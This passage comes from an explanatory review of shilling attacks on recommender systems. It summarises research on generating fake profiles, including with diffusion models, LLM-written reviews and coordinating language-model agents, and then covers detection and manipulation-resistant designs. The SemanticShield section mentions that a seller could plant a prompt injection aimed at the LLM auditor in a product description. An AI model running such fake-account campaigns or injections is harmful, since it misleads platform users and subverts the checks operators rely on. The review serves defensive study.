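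Imitating real users also made attacks less effective. When Lin and colleagues removed the network that checks profiles for realism, their attack became stronger against all six recommenders on MovieLens. Against one of them, the share of users it reached rose from 18% to 56%.

Huang asked how many fake users an attack needs, and tested an attack that used only one. The attacker could see all the ratings but knew nothing about the recommender, and the single profile could contain up to 50 items. The tests covered each of seven recommenders on three data sets: Amazon car products, Amazon tools and the music site Last.fm. In 16 of the 21 tests, the single profile got the target item into at least half as many top-50 lists as the best earlier attack did with 50 profiles. In an item-item system for tools, it got the item into the lists of 19.4% of users, compared with 29.5% for the best 50-profile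 attack. Older methods limited to one profile reached at most 4.2%. In the weakest result, the single profile reached 0.7% of users, compared with 8.1% for the best 50-profile attack.

A 50-item profile is large for some of these data sets, but its size can't fully explain the results. The average user in the car products data had rated seven items, so the fake user supplied about as many ratings as seven real ones. The average Last.fm user, however, had about 99 recorded interactions, and the single profile still passed the halfway mark in six of the seven tests there.

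### Diffusion models, written reviews and teams of agents

Newer attacks use the technology behind image generators and chatbots. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, 2025) trained one to produce fake users, guiding each step with information about the target item and a real user who had chosen it. The attacker knew a random quarter of the interactions and nothing about the recommender's design. Fake users equaled 1% of real ones, or about nine accounts in the smaller of two MovieLens data sets, 60 in the larger one and 28 on Douban, a Chinese review site. When pushing unpopular items, the attack reached 1% to 160% more users than the best earlier attack, depending on the data and the recommender.

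Some recommenders learn from written reviews as well as star ratings. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a review for each fake rating. The attacker saw only some of the ratings and reviews, plus public product information, and didn't know how the recommender worked. They used Amazon data on musical instruments and car products and Yelp data on businesses, and added fake users equal to 3% of the real ones, or between 43 and 88 accounts.

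Against three recommenders that use only ratings, the attack reached 14% to 41% more users than its strongest predecessor, which also generated reviews. The fake reviews could therefore have helped only indirectly. The attack tunes its fake ratings on a substitute model that does use reviews, which may have made those ratings more effective. An AI assistant that reads reviews for its user is more directly exposed to fake ones, as discussed in a later section.

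In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to plan the attack. These are programs in which a language model decides what to do and acts through software. A coordinating agent directs a group of fake accounts over several rounds. It checks how far the target has risen in the lists shown to those accounts, then decides which accounts should explore, promote the target, rate other items or do nothing. Like reinforcement learning, this method relies on feedback, but it needs no training beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues see the threat growing as websites let AI agents rate, review and buy things for people.

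The tests used six public data sets and gave every attack the same number of fake users. Against recommenders based on matrix factorization and related neural models, the new attack put unpopular targets into 2.4 to 2.9 times as many top-ten lists as the best earlier attack. The attacker didn't know the recommender's type or settings but did start from the existing table of interactions. Using a language model doesn't explain the gain by itself. In the matrix factorization test on MovieLens, two earlier attacks with language models reached 1.27% and 1.36% of users, about the same as the 1.34% for an older attack based on reinforcement learning.

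The table shows two results for each of these attacks. The percentages are the share of users who had the target in their top 50 recommendations for Qiao and colleagues, and in their top ten for the others.

| Attack | Data | Recommender | No attack | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model (Qiao and colleagues) | Douban | EGCF | 0.00% | 0.70% | 1.82% |
| Diffusion model (Qiao and colleagues) | MovieLens, small | LightCCF | 3.43% | 3.63% | 3.67% |
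| Written reviews (Yang and colleagues) | Musical instruments | DeepCoNN | 0.0% | 39.9% | 56.2% |
| Written reviews (Yang and colleagues) | Yelp | DeepCoNN | 0.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Group of agents (Nguyen and colleagues) | MovieLens, small | Matrix factorization | 0.18% | 1.36% | 4.00% |
| Group of agents (Nguyen and colleagues) | MovieLens Tag Genome | GMF | 0.02% | 0.29% | 0.82% |

The 160% improvement is in the first row, where more than 98% of users still never saw the target item. The attack never reached more than 3.9% of users in Qiao and colleagues' tests with unpopular items. It reached more users with popular items but hardly beat earlier attacks, with 16.7% against 16.4% on the smaller MovieLens set.

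The review attack's much higher figures are probably partly due to the data. The average musical instrument had about 11 reviews, so 43 fake users could easily outnumber the honest reviewers of a typical product. In the smaller MovieLens set, the average film had 38 ratings, and Qiao and colleagues added only nine fake users. DeepCoNN also takes review text as input, so the generated text could affect its predictions directly.

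### How far the results reach real platforms

All these experiments ran on downloaded data, and four of them used the same MovieLens set of about 940 users, where 1% means nine accounts. On a service with 100 million users, 1% would be a million accounts, and few attackers could create that many without anyone noticing.

But the percentage of users may be the wrong measure, because in matrix factorization, as in user-user systems, fake users can easily outnumber a new product's few honest raters, however large the service is. A large service does make the product compete with millions of others for a place on anyone's list. The tests may also leave out some of the easiest victims. Lin and colleagues excluded users with few ratings from their tests of both AUSH and Leg-UP because "they are too vulnerable".

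Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can know. Lin and colleagues consider full access to the ratings reasonable, since sites such as Yelp publish users' histories. Yang and colleagues call it impractical, because a company may restrict or deliberately alter what outsiders see, and collecting so much data takes resources. Both have a point, but public pages show ratings and reviews, not the clicks and page views that many platforms also learn from, so a substitute model trained only on ratings could be a poor copy of such a platform. The operator holds all the data and can run even Li and colleagues' worst-case attack against a copy of its own system.

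Commercial systems are also more complicated than the ones in these tests. Lin and colleagues point out that they often combine several models and change frequently. Qiao and colleagues note that collaborative filtering is still central to industrial systems, particularly in the early stages that narrow down a huge catalog. If fake profiles get an item through such a stage, the item still has to do well in later stages, which the experiments don't include.

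There is little evidence of attacks outside the laboratory. The papers on AUSH, Leg-UP and the single-user attack all state that Sony, Amazon and eBay reported suffering from shilling, and cite Lam and Riedl's 2004 paper. Yang and colleagues repeat the statement and cite the Leg-UP paper among their sources. But of the three cases, only Amazon's involved tampering with a recommender's data.

The same papers cite better evidence from two teams that manipulated live services, including YouTube, Amazon and Yelp. One team faked visits to pairs of items so that the system would link them. Both experiments came before AUSH and its successors, so they don't show whether generated profiles would work better on a live service than simple ones. Outsiders can hardly test that without misleading real customers. Companies could test it on private copies of their systems, but they disclose little about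 the attacks they face.

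## How well can fake profiles be detected?

An operator who can recognize fake profiles can remove them before they distort anyone's recommendations. Fake profiles usually differ from real ones, because they all have to rate the target and the programs that generate them rarely reproduce people's habits exactly. Some differences are obvious, such as an account that enters 100 ratings in one minute, an example Williams (2006) gives in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*. But an attacker can slow down, so most detectors examine the ratings themselves.

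### Two measures of a suspicious profile

In 2005, Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed two measures that many later detectors adopted. The first is rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_i \frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{NR_i}$$

The sum covers the $N_u$ items that user $u$ has rated. Each term is the gap between the user's rating and the item's average rating, divided by the number of ratings the item has, $NR_i$. An unusual rating of an obscure film therefore raises the score much more than an unusual rating of *Titanic*. A high score is suspicious because attackers give extreme ratings to their targets, which are often items that few people have rated.

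Suppose ten people have given a film 3 stars on average. A single fake 5-star rating raises the average to 3.18. The fake rating is 1.82 above that average, so it adds 1.82/11, or 0.165, to the sum. If the film had 500 ratings, the same 5 stars would add only 0.004. But if 50 fake users give 5 stars to the film with ten ratings, its average rises to 4.67 and each fake rating adds only 0.33/60, or 0.006. A large enough attack moves the average so close to the fake ratings that they no longer stand out.

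The second measure, DegSim, is the average similarity between a user and the $k$ users most similar to them:

$$\mathrm{DegSim}_u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v} w_{u,v}$$

Here $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity that the user-user method uses to choose neighbors. Fake users made from the same recipe tend to resemble one another more closely than real people do, so their DegSim scores are often unusually high. Long profiles full of random ratings can have unusually low scores because they match hardly any real person's taste. Williams found that DegSim is least informative for profiles of medium length, and most real profiles are about that long.

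Both measures also flag honest users with unusual tastes. Williams notes that collaborative filtering serves these users especially well because it can find others who share their tastes. A detector that removes these users would weaken one of the system's main strengths.

### Training a classifier on known attacks

Burke, Mobasher and colleagues combined these measures with others and fed them to a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new cases. Many of the added measures are each designed to detect one type of attack. In an average attack, for instance, every rating except the target's should be close to that item's average rating. Because the target is unknown, the detector tries each top-rated item in the profile as the target and keeps the one that makes the remaining ratings look most like an average attack. For segment attacks, it measures the gap between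 a profile's top ratings and its other ratings. Another measure checks whether many profiles seem to have the same target.

Williams, who worked in this group, tested a classifier with 15 such measures on the smaller MovieLens data set. He trained it on half the data plus 19 simulated attacks, then ran it on the other half with new attacks added. When fake users equaled 1% of real ones, the classifier easily found random and bandwagon attacks, even those with short profiles. It had more trouble with short profiles from average and segment attacks.

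Detection also depended on the size of the attack. As the number of fake users grew, the classifier found a smaller share of those from random, average and bandwagon attacks, probably because having so many fakes made the fakes' rating patterns seem normal. Segment attacks became easier to find as they grew, since their profiles are nearly identical. But the classifier did very poorly against segment attacks when the number of fake users was 0.5% of the number of real users, and even very small segment attacks had a strong effect on the users they targeted.

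The classifier also removed about 3% of real profiles when there was no attack. This raised the average prediction error from 0.7742 to 0.7772 stars, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

### Why most flagged accounts may be real

When fake accounts are rare, a detector that wrongly flags even a few percent of real accounts can flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts and 1% of them are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It therefore flags 950 fake accounts and 4,950 real ones, so only 16% of the flagged accounts are fake. Researchers call this share the detector's precision, and they call the share of fake accounts it catches, here 95%, its recall or detection rate.

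Precision is low here because there are 99 times as many real accounts as fake ones. If only 0.1% of accounts were fake, precision would drop below 2%. To reach 90% precision in the original example, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one real account in 1,000.

The same thing happens at the scale of Williams's experiments, with 943 MovieLens users. Wrongly flagging 3% of real users would remove 28 people, while a 1% attack contains only nine fake profiles.

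The operator would do little harm by leaving 28 people's ratings out of other users' predictions, but banning those people would be unfair and bad for business. The operator could also give flagged accounts a second test. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 903 fake accounts and 248 real ones in the example would fail both, and precision would rise to 78%. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, since a person who fails one test because of unusual tastes may well fail the other for the same reason.

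### Finding fake profiles without examples

A classifier needs labeled examples of attacks, and operators may have few real ones to train it on. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, looked for methods that don't need them. His best-known detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the main patterns in a large table. It works like this:

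1. Standardize each profile by subtracting the user's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings. This makes generous and harsh raters comparable.
2. For every pair of users, calculate how closely their standardized ratings rise and fall together across items.
3. Find the leading principal components, which are the few patterns that account for most of this shared variation. In each component, every user has a weight that indicates how much he or she contributes to the pattern.
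4. Square each user's weights in the leading components, add them up, and flag the users with the lowest totals.

Fake users end up with low totals even though they resemble one another closely, because a component's strength also depends on how many users share the pattern. If $n$ users all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another and no correlation with anyone else, their component has a strength of $1+(n-1)\rho$.

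Suppose 3,000 real users belong to three equally large taste groups, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Each group's component has a strength of about 101. Fifty fake users with a correlation of 0.5 produce a component with a strength of only 25.5. If the detector uses the three leading components, all three describe real users, and the fake users' totals are zero. With 250 fake users, their component would have a strength of 125.5 and be the strongest of all. The detector would then classify the fake users as typical and flag real users instead.

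The operator also has to decide how many of the lowest-scoring users to flag, which is difficult without knowing the size of the attack. *Detection Of Shilling Attack In Collaborative Filtering Recommender System By Pca* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to correct a bad choice. According to Sundar and colleagues, the method checks how hard it is to separate the flagged users from the others by RDMA and similar measures. If the two groups are hard to separate, the flagged group probably includes many real users, so the method changes some of the labels.

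Mehta reported high accuracy, but a later version of the method did badly in tests reported in *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The tests added 60 fake users to a MovieLens data set with 6,040 real ones. The detector found 53% of the fake users from a random attack, 75% from a bandwagon attack, and none from four newer attacks that use machine learning to build the profiles. It also wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of real users in every test. Even in the bandwagon test, its best result on this data set, it would have flagged 45 fake users and about 989 real ones, a precision of 4%.

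The choice of items may be part of the reason. Sundar and colleagues describe a disguise called average over popular, in which the attacker picks filler items only from the most popular ones. Real users rate these items too, so the fake users would contribute more to the same patterns and no longer have the lowest totals. Attacks that learn from real profiles may end up doing something similar.

### Looking for accounts that act together

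Williams points out that a single profile matching an attack pattern may be a coincidence, but a thousand with the same target probably aren't. Group detection looks for this kind of coordination. A typical method links accounts that have rated the same items, often at around the same time, and then searches the network for unusually tight clusters. It scores each cluster as a whole, so it can find fake users whose individual profiles look ordinary. Bryan and colleagues took a related approach, using a measure from genetics that helps find groups of genes with similar activity under some conditions. Sundar and colleagues consider this approach useful against both standard and disguised attacks.

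An operator can also look for attacks by monitoring items instead of accounts. Williams compared each film's average rating with those of similar films and, in another test, with the film's own earlier ratings in three-day intervals. The first comparison often missed small push attacks on films that already had high ratings and a fair number of raters, because a few more 5-star ratings don't make such a film look unusual.

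Some studies have searched for coordinated activity on real platforms. *Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* ranks suspicious groups of real users on Amazon.cn by several measures of group behavior. In *Distortion as a validation criterion in the identification of suspicious reviews*, Wu, Greene and colleagues (2010) examined 29,799 TripAdvisor reviews of Irish hotels. They looked for positive reviews from people who had reviewed nothing else and checked whether these reviews arrived close together.

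At one hotel, 101 of 121 reviews fit this description, far more than the usual share. But their text seemed genuine, and deleting them hardly affected the hotel's ranking because its other reviews were positive too. Wu and colleagues suspect that the hotel had simply asked satisfied guests to post reviews. At another hotel, two such reviews came right after a very negative one. Deleting the two lowered the average from 4 stars to 3.3, and the researchers thought that the management had probably written them. They could not confirm either guess.

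Wu and colleagues therefore added invented hotels with fake reviews, modeled on a real case from Apple's App Store. In 2009 Apple removed a supplier's apps for posting fake reviews. For one app, 42 of 44 reviews appeared to be fake. They had arrived so close together that the researchers' timing measure could easily have caught them, yet Apple didn't notice until a user complained. The researchers' other measure, the proportion of positive reviews from one-time reviewers, ranked invented hotels with ten or more fake reviews among the 20 most suspicious of 849. It ranked a hotel with five fake reviews 29th and missed one with two.

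Newer group detectors have given results that vary widely with the attack and the dataset. Li and colleagues tested GAGE, which clusters accounts in a network, and DGA-MFCA, which compares several kinds of user behavior. On the film data, GAGE caught every fake user from a bandwagon attack and none from a random attack, while DGA-MFCA caught all the random attackers and 28% of the bandwagon ones. On data from a news site, DGA-MFCA caught every bandwagon attacker and no random ones. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would have trouble choosing between the two detectors.

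### Having a language model audit the histories

The detectors so far treat items as interchangeable entries in a table. Li and colleagues' system, SemanticShield, also uses information about what the items are. A fake user's history may combine items that a real person would be unlikely to choose together, even if its statistics look normal.

To avoid auditing every user, SemanticShield first selects those who are extremely similar to at least one other user or who choose an unusually high share of unpopular items. A language model then receives the titles and descriptions of the items in each selected user's history, along with background on how real users of the site behave, and classifies the user as real or fake.

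Li and colleagues first used Llama 3 70B, a large general-purpose model from Meta, without further training. They then trained a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward depended on reaching the right verdict, with a larger penalty for accepting a fake user than for rejecting a real one. The rest came from following the answer format and numbering the reasoning steps, minus a penalty if the reasoning contradicted the verdict.

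The table shows average results against six attacks. CBS is an older detector that treats accounts as more suspicious when they share items with suspicious accounts. Precision is calculated here from the other two figures, assuming one fake user per 100 real ones.

| Detector | Films: fakes caught | Films: real users flagged | Films: precision | Clothing: fakes caught | Clothing: real users flagged | Clothing: precision |
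|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21.4% | 16.8% | 1% | 26.4% | 31.7% | 1% |
| GAGE | 40.3% | 24.9% | 2% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 12% |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.9% | 10.1% | 6% | 65.0% | 7.7% | 8% |
| CBS | 95.0% | 1.6% | 37% | 76.9% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Llama 3 audit | 92.7% | 0.7% | 56% | 91.6% | 2.3% | 29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 99.7% | 0.5% | 66% |

SemanticShield was by far the best detector, mainly because it flagged so few real users. Even so, with this share of fake accounts, about a third of the accounts it flagged in the clothing data would be real. The PCA detector had a precision of 1%, which is no better than it would get by picking users at random.

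SemanticShield had an advantage in this comparison because Li and colleagues trained it on examples of the same six attacks. They also tested it on two attacks it had not been trained on, and it caught 97% to 100% of the fake users. One of these attacks, GOAT, generates profiles with neural networks, as AUSH does. This result is encouraging because the PCA detector failed completely against some learned attacks.

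However, none of these attacks was designed to get past an auditor that reads titles and descriptions. An attacker who knew about the audit could use another language model to write a believable history, such as that of a parent who buys running gear and children's clothes. The attacker could also try to avoid being selected in the first stage, since SemanticShield accepts everyone it doesn't select there. A dishonest seller could put a prompt injection for the auditor in a product description. Li and colleagues didn't test any of these tactics.

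### The honest crowd and the adaptive attacker

All these detectors need many honest users for comparison. RDMA works only if most of an item's ratings are genuine, and PCA only if the strongest patterns come from real people. SemanticShield depends less directly on other users, but it was trained on real users' histories, and its first stage compares users with one another. Detection is therefore hardest where honest data are scarce, as with a new product that has only a few ratings. An assistant's memory of one person may contain no other users for comparison, a problem covered in a later section.

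Researchers also have to assume that the original users in their data are real. Williams assumed that MovieLens contained no attacks, and Li and colleagues counted all the original users as genuine. The precision and recall they report therefore measure how well a detector finds the fake users they added themselves. If a skilled attacker had already added some profiles, the researchers would have labeled them as real, and a classifier would have learned to accept similar ones.

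Many of the measures also require star ratings. A click has no rating to compare with an average, so RDMA can't be applied to it directly. Sundar and colleagues limited their survey to systems with explicit ratings and called for more research on systems that learn from behavior.

Williams argues that detection can help even if attackers change their methods to avoid it. The classic attacks work well because researchers designed them to exploit weaknesses in recommendation algorithms. An attacker who departs from these designs should therefore lose some effectiveness and need more fake users to make up for it, and a larger attack is easier to notice in other ways.

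To test this, Williams disguised average and random attacks in three ways. Giving the target 4 stars instead of 5 hardly affected detection. Adding a little random noise to the filler ratings made the profiles much harder to detect, as did raising or lowering those ratings by a different amount for each fake user. These two disguises reduced the classifier's recall by over 37% for short profiles in an average push attack, and by over 50% in a random nuke attack. Yet on a system without a detector, the disguised profiles shifted predictions almost as much as the originals did.

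In other cases, evading detection can weaken an attack more. Leg-UP, for example, did more damage when its profiles didn't have to look realistic, so even an imperfect detector may be worth having.

Detection also works better when the recommender gives less weight to similarities based on only a few shared ratings. Short profiles are the hardest to detect, but they share few items with anyone, so this rule removes much of their influence. Longer profiles keep more influence but are easier to detect. With both defenses, none of the average or random attacks that Williams tried shifted predictions by more than 0.06 stars, compared with 0.86 in the basic system. He warns that the combination may work less well against attackers who rate popular items, as in the bandwagon attack.

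## Can a recommender be built so that fake profiles matter little?

An operator can also leave fake profiles in the data and choose a recommendation method that they barely affect, which avoids having to work out which accounts are fake. The difficulty is keeping the recommendations good. Resnick and Sami (2008) point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that a recommender that ignored every rating would be perfectly secure. Nobody would want to use it, though, so a design should be judged by how much accuracy it gives up for the protection it provides.

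### Giving unusual ratings less weight

Ordinary matrix factorization squares its errors, so a 4-star error counts 16 times as much as a 1-star error. Statisticians have long used M-estimators to reduce the influence of such outliers. One common version squares small errors but lets the penalty for larger ones grow only in proportion to their size. Suppose nine people give a film 3 stars and one fake user gives it 5. The value with the smallest total squared error is the average, 3.2. If only errors of up to half a star are squared, the best value is 3.06.

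Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, built a version of matrix factorization that uses M-estimators, which give less weight to ratings that fit the model poorly. They concluded that M-estimators don't make recommendations significantly more stable under attack, although their algorithm could recommend better than existing ones. That improvement may come from giving less weight to honest users' careless ratings.

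Several features of shilling may explain the lack of protection. On a five-star scale, ratings can differ by at most 4 stars, so limiting outliers helps less than in data where one bad entry can be a thousand times too large. The recommender also learns a list of numbers for each fake user and adjusts it to fit that user's ratings, so even an extreme rating may not produce a large error. Finally, an outlier is a value that differs from most of the others, and most of the ratings may be fake. If 10 real users give a film 3 stars and 20 fake users give it 5, the plain average is 4.33, but the M-estimator gives 4.75 because it treats the honest ratings as the outliers. Fake ratings can easily outnumber real ones when a product is new and has few ratings.

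*Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization* (Cheng and Hurley, 2010) uses a method that leaves out the ratings with the largest errors entirely. Leaving out one rating in ten would bring the film with a single fake rating back to exactly 3 stars, but it would discard three honest ratings from the film with 20 fake ones.

### Training against the worst small change

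Adversarial training comes from research on classifiers, where the training program looks for small changes to the input that would cause the most errors and then teaches the model to withstand them. One way to apply it to a recommender is to disturb the numbers that the model has learned:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L(\theta+\Delta)$$

$\theta$ again stands for everything the recommender learns and $L$ for its error on the ratings. The inner step finds the change $\Delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the error the most. The outer step chooses values of $\theta$ that still work reasonably well after that change.

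Making a recommender withstand disturbances can lower or raise its accuracy. The model may fit the honest ratings less closely. But a model whose predictions depend on very exact values has often fitted chance patterns in the data, and discouraging this can improve its predictions for new items.

The protection is harder to judge, because $\epsilon$ limits how far the model's numbers move, while an attacker's limit is how many fake profiles they can add. One fake profile moves the numbers for a film with few ratings much further than those for a popular film, so a model trained to withstand the smaller change might not withstand the larger one.

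In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that defenses of this kind have been shown to work only against known attacks. An attacker who knows the defense can design a new attack, which then requires a new defense. Certified robustness avoids this cycle by proving a limit on the effect of any attack of a given size, whatever form it takes.

### Making raters earn their influence

Resnick and Sami prove a limit on the damage fake profiles can do under an algorithm called the influence limiter. It borrows an idea from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event and the price serves as a forecast. Traders make money when they move the price toward the truth and lose money when they move it away. Under the influence limiter, raters gain or lose influence instead, depending on whether their ratings make the system's predictions more or less accurate.

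Suppose a system recommends items to Alice. Whenever another user rates an item, the system records how much the rating changes its prediction for Alice. If Alice later rates the item, the system can calculate whether the change made the prediction better or worse. A user who has improved the predictions for Alice may change later ones by more. The system limits each change so that a rating can do no more harm than all the good the user has done so far, plus a small starting allowance.

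The operator sets that allowance by choosing the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, $m$, and the total damage it can tolerate, $c$. Each account starts with $c/m$. Suppose the operator measures damage in stars of prediction error and chooses $m=100$ and $c=1$. A new account then starts with 0.01 stars. Eve opens an account and gives her own book 5 stars. Without the limiter, this might raise the rating predicted for Alice from 3 to 3.5. With the limiter, the prediction rises only to 3.01. If Alice reads the book and gives it 2 stars, Eve's account has used up its allowance and can't affect Alice's predictions until it has helped with other items.

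No account can do more than $c/m$ of net harm, so $m$ accounts together can't do more than $c$. Resnick and Sami prove this under mild technical assumptions about the attack, without assuming anything about how many raters are honest. Their guarantee is unusual because the detectors in the previous section all needed many honest raters for comparison. Users who want as much influence as possible also have a reason to rate honestly, because rating accurately gives them the most influence.

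The standard disguises don't help Eve here. If the system already predicts about the usual rating of a filler item for Alice, a fake user who gives it that rating hardly changes the prediction and earns little. Using identical fake accounts doesn't help much either, because once one of them has corrected a prediction, the others add nothing.

Eve could instead buy accounts that have already earned influence. Resnick and Sami mention a market of this sort around Digg, a site that recommended articles, where people could pay to have users rate their articles highly. The net limit also covers a purchased account, but only by subtracting the help the account gave before Eve bought it from the harm it does afterward.

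### The cost to honest newcomers

An honest new user starts with the same tiny allowance as a fake one, so the system at first ignores most of what they contribute. Resnick and Sami measure the loss as information. Over all the items a genuine user rates, the information discarded is at most proportional to

$$\log\frac{m}{c}$$

This grows slowly. With $c=1$, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles the bound on the loss per honest user.

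A simple attack shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose Eve opens 1,000 accounts that guess at random whether Alice will like each of ten items. The chance of ten correct guesses is 1 in 1,024, so about one account will probably get them all right by luck. A system that fully trusted anyone with ten correct answers would then trust that account. To be equally safe against a million such accounts, it would have to require about 20 correct answers from everyone, including honest newcomers.

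Resnick and Sami prove that any algorithm with the same protection as theirs must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of $\log(m/c)$ from each genuine rater, where $m$ is the number of fake accounts and $c$ is the limit on the damage they can do. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore everyone, so the operator still needs some way to make accounts expensive or scarce.

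In practice, a new rater may take a long time to earn influence. The rater earns it separately for each person, or for each group of people who get identical recommendations, and only from items that the person later rates too. Since most of the rating matrix is blank, the rater and that person may have few items in common. Resnick and Sami wanted to combine evidence from several people, but left how to do so safely to later research.

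Their limit also covers only the immediate change in a prediction. A false rating can do further damage by changing how the system interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger in recommenders than in prediction markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily calculate these effects in advance.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) later presented a protocol for a related problem, in which members of a community repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol guarantees that each user's worst-case loss doesn't grow with the size of the community, and the guarantee holds at the same time for groups with incompatible tastes. But it limits the damage from each malicious user, so an attacker with many identities can presumably still do more harm than one with few.

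### How a long history protects its owner

The influence limiter judges each rater by their record. Yan and Van Roy found that some recommenders do something similar without tracking anyone's reputation. They call these recommenders linear. In a linear recommender, every stored profile contributes its own estimate of how likely each possible set of tastes is, and the system averages these estimates with equal weight. If a share $r$ of the profiles are fake, the result is a mixture:

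$$P_{\text{all}} = (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}} + r\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

$P_{\text{honest}}$ is what the system would predict from the honest profiles alone, and $P_{\text{fake}}$ is what it would predict from the fake ones alone.

When Alice rates products, the system adjusts the weight of each part according to how well that part predicted her ratings. Suppose 10% of the profiles are fake, so the honest part starts with nine times the weight of the fake part. If the honest part gives each of Alice's ratings a probability of 70% and the fake part gives it 50%, each rating multiplies that ratio by 1.4. After ten ratings, the honest part has about 260 times the weight of the fake part, whose share has fallen from 10% to 0.4%.

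Fake profiles can resist this by predicting Alice's ratings well, but then they do little damage, at least on the products she has rated. Yan and Van Roy turn this into a bound:

$$\text{average distortion}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of products that the person receiving recommendations has rated. Distortion is the difference between the probabilities predicted with and without the fake profiles, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

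The bound follows from the mixture. Whatever ratings Alice enters, their probability under the mixture is at least $1-r$ times their probability under the honest part, because the fake part can only add to it. The logarithm of the honest part's probability divided by the mixture's is therefore at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$. Averaged over honest users, this logarithm equals the sum of the distortions in all $n$ predictions, so the average distortion per prediction is at most $\frac{1}{n}\ln(1/(1-r))$.

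The total is therefore the same however many products Alice rates. It is 0.105 when 10% of the profiles are fake and 0.693 when half are. The bound doesn't depend on the number of products or users, and it holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every honest rating.

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is hard to interpret, so Yan and Van Roy also convert it into lost accuracy. If the system predicts only whether people will like a product or not, its share of correct predictions falls by at most

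$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

For $r=10\%$ and $n=21$, this is the square root of 0.105/42, or about 0.05. A system that is right 80% of the time without an attack would still be right about 75% of the time during an attack if it required 21 ratings from each new user before making recommendations. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Share of fake profiles | Largest loss after 21 ratings | Largest loss after 100 ratings | Ratings needed to keep the loss below 5 points |
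|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 3 |
| 10% | 5.0 points | 2.3 points | 22 |
| 30% | 9.2 points | 4.2 points | 72 |
| 50% | 12.8 points | 5.9 points | 139 |

Few services could ask a newcomer for 139 ratings, but an attacker would also struggle to supply half the profiles on a popular service. Like the influence limiter, this protection puts new users at a disadvantage. Under the influence limiter, their ratings have little effect on what others see. With this method, they either wait for recommendations or accept less reliable ones.

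The proof also assumes that honest users' ratings follow the patterns in the system's honest data. If Alice's tastes are unlike those in any honest profile, the honest part may predict her ratings no better than the fake part does, and the weights would shift slowly or even in the wrong direction.

### Why neighbor methods escape the bound

A user-user method picks the profiles closest to Alice's and ignores the rest, instead of weighing all profiles by how well they have predicted her ratings. An attacker can design fake profiles to be among those it picks.

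Yan and Van Roy construct an example in which all honest users like odd-numbered products and dislike even-numbered ones, but most have rated only some of them. For each honest profile, the attacker adds a copy with the wrong rating in every blank. Alice shares the honest users' tastes and rates the products in order. The neighbor method scores each profile by its agreements with Alice's ratings minus its disagreements, so an honest profile with blanks scores lower than a fake one with enough copied correct ratings.

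Each time Alice reaches an odd-numbered product, her closest neighbors are split equally among honest users, fakes that copied those users' correct rating, and fakes that filled in a wrong one. The system therefore predicts 2/3 when the correct rating is 1. Fakes that were wrong about a product then drop out of her closest neighbors, but so do honest users who left it blank, and the proportions stay the same. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, stays at 0.24 however many products she rates. With a linear method and the same share of fakes, the error can't exceed 0.13 after 21 ratings or 0.06 after 100. A linear method can give a profile partial credit for a blank and almost none for a wrong rating, so honest profiles gradually gain weight.

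The example is artificial, so Yan and Van Roy also ran a test on Netflix data covering 500 films. They used 4,000 real users as the honest profiles and another 1,000 as the people receiving predictions. They then added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each fake profile gave top ratings to the same 250 films and realistic ratings to some of the others.

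Yan and Van Roy compared a user-user method with ten neighbors, a linear method called kernel density estimation, and naive Bayes, which sorts people into types with similar tastes. Under certain assumptions, naive Bayes behaves like a linear method when it has enough data. Fake profiles distorted the neighbor method far beyond the bound, while the other two methods stayed below it. For users with long histories, naive Bayes was also the most accurate of the three without an attack and the neighbor method was the least accurate, so the protection didn't require giving up accuracy compared with the neighbor method. Yan and Van Roy describe all three methods as reasonable but not competitive with Netflix's own system.

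For users with short histories, kernel density estimation resisted the attack better than naive Bayes, partly because it was more cautious. Suppose half of the honest profiles like everything and the other half are blank. For a new user, the neighbor method predicts 1, while kernel density estimation predicts about 3/4 because it counts the blank profiles as undecided. If the attacker then adds an equal number of profiles, half disliking everything and half blank, both predictions fall to 1/2. The kernel density prediction moves only half as far, but it also started further from what the honest raters had reported.

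### Letting many recommenders vote

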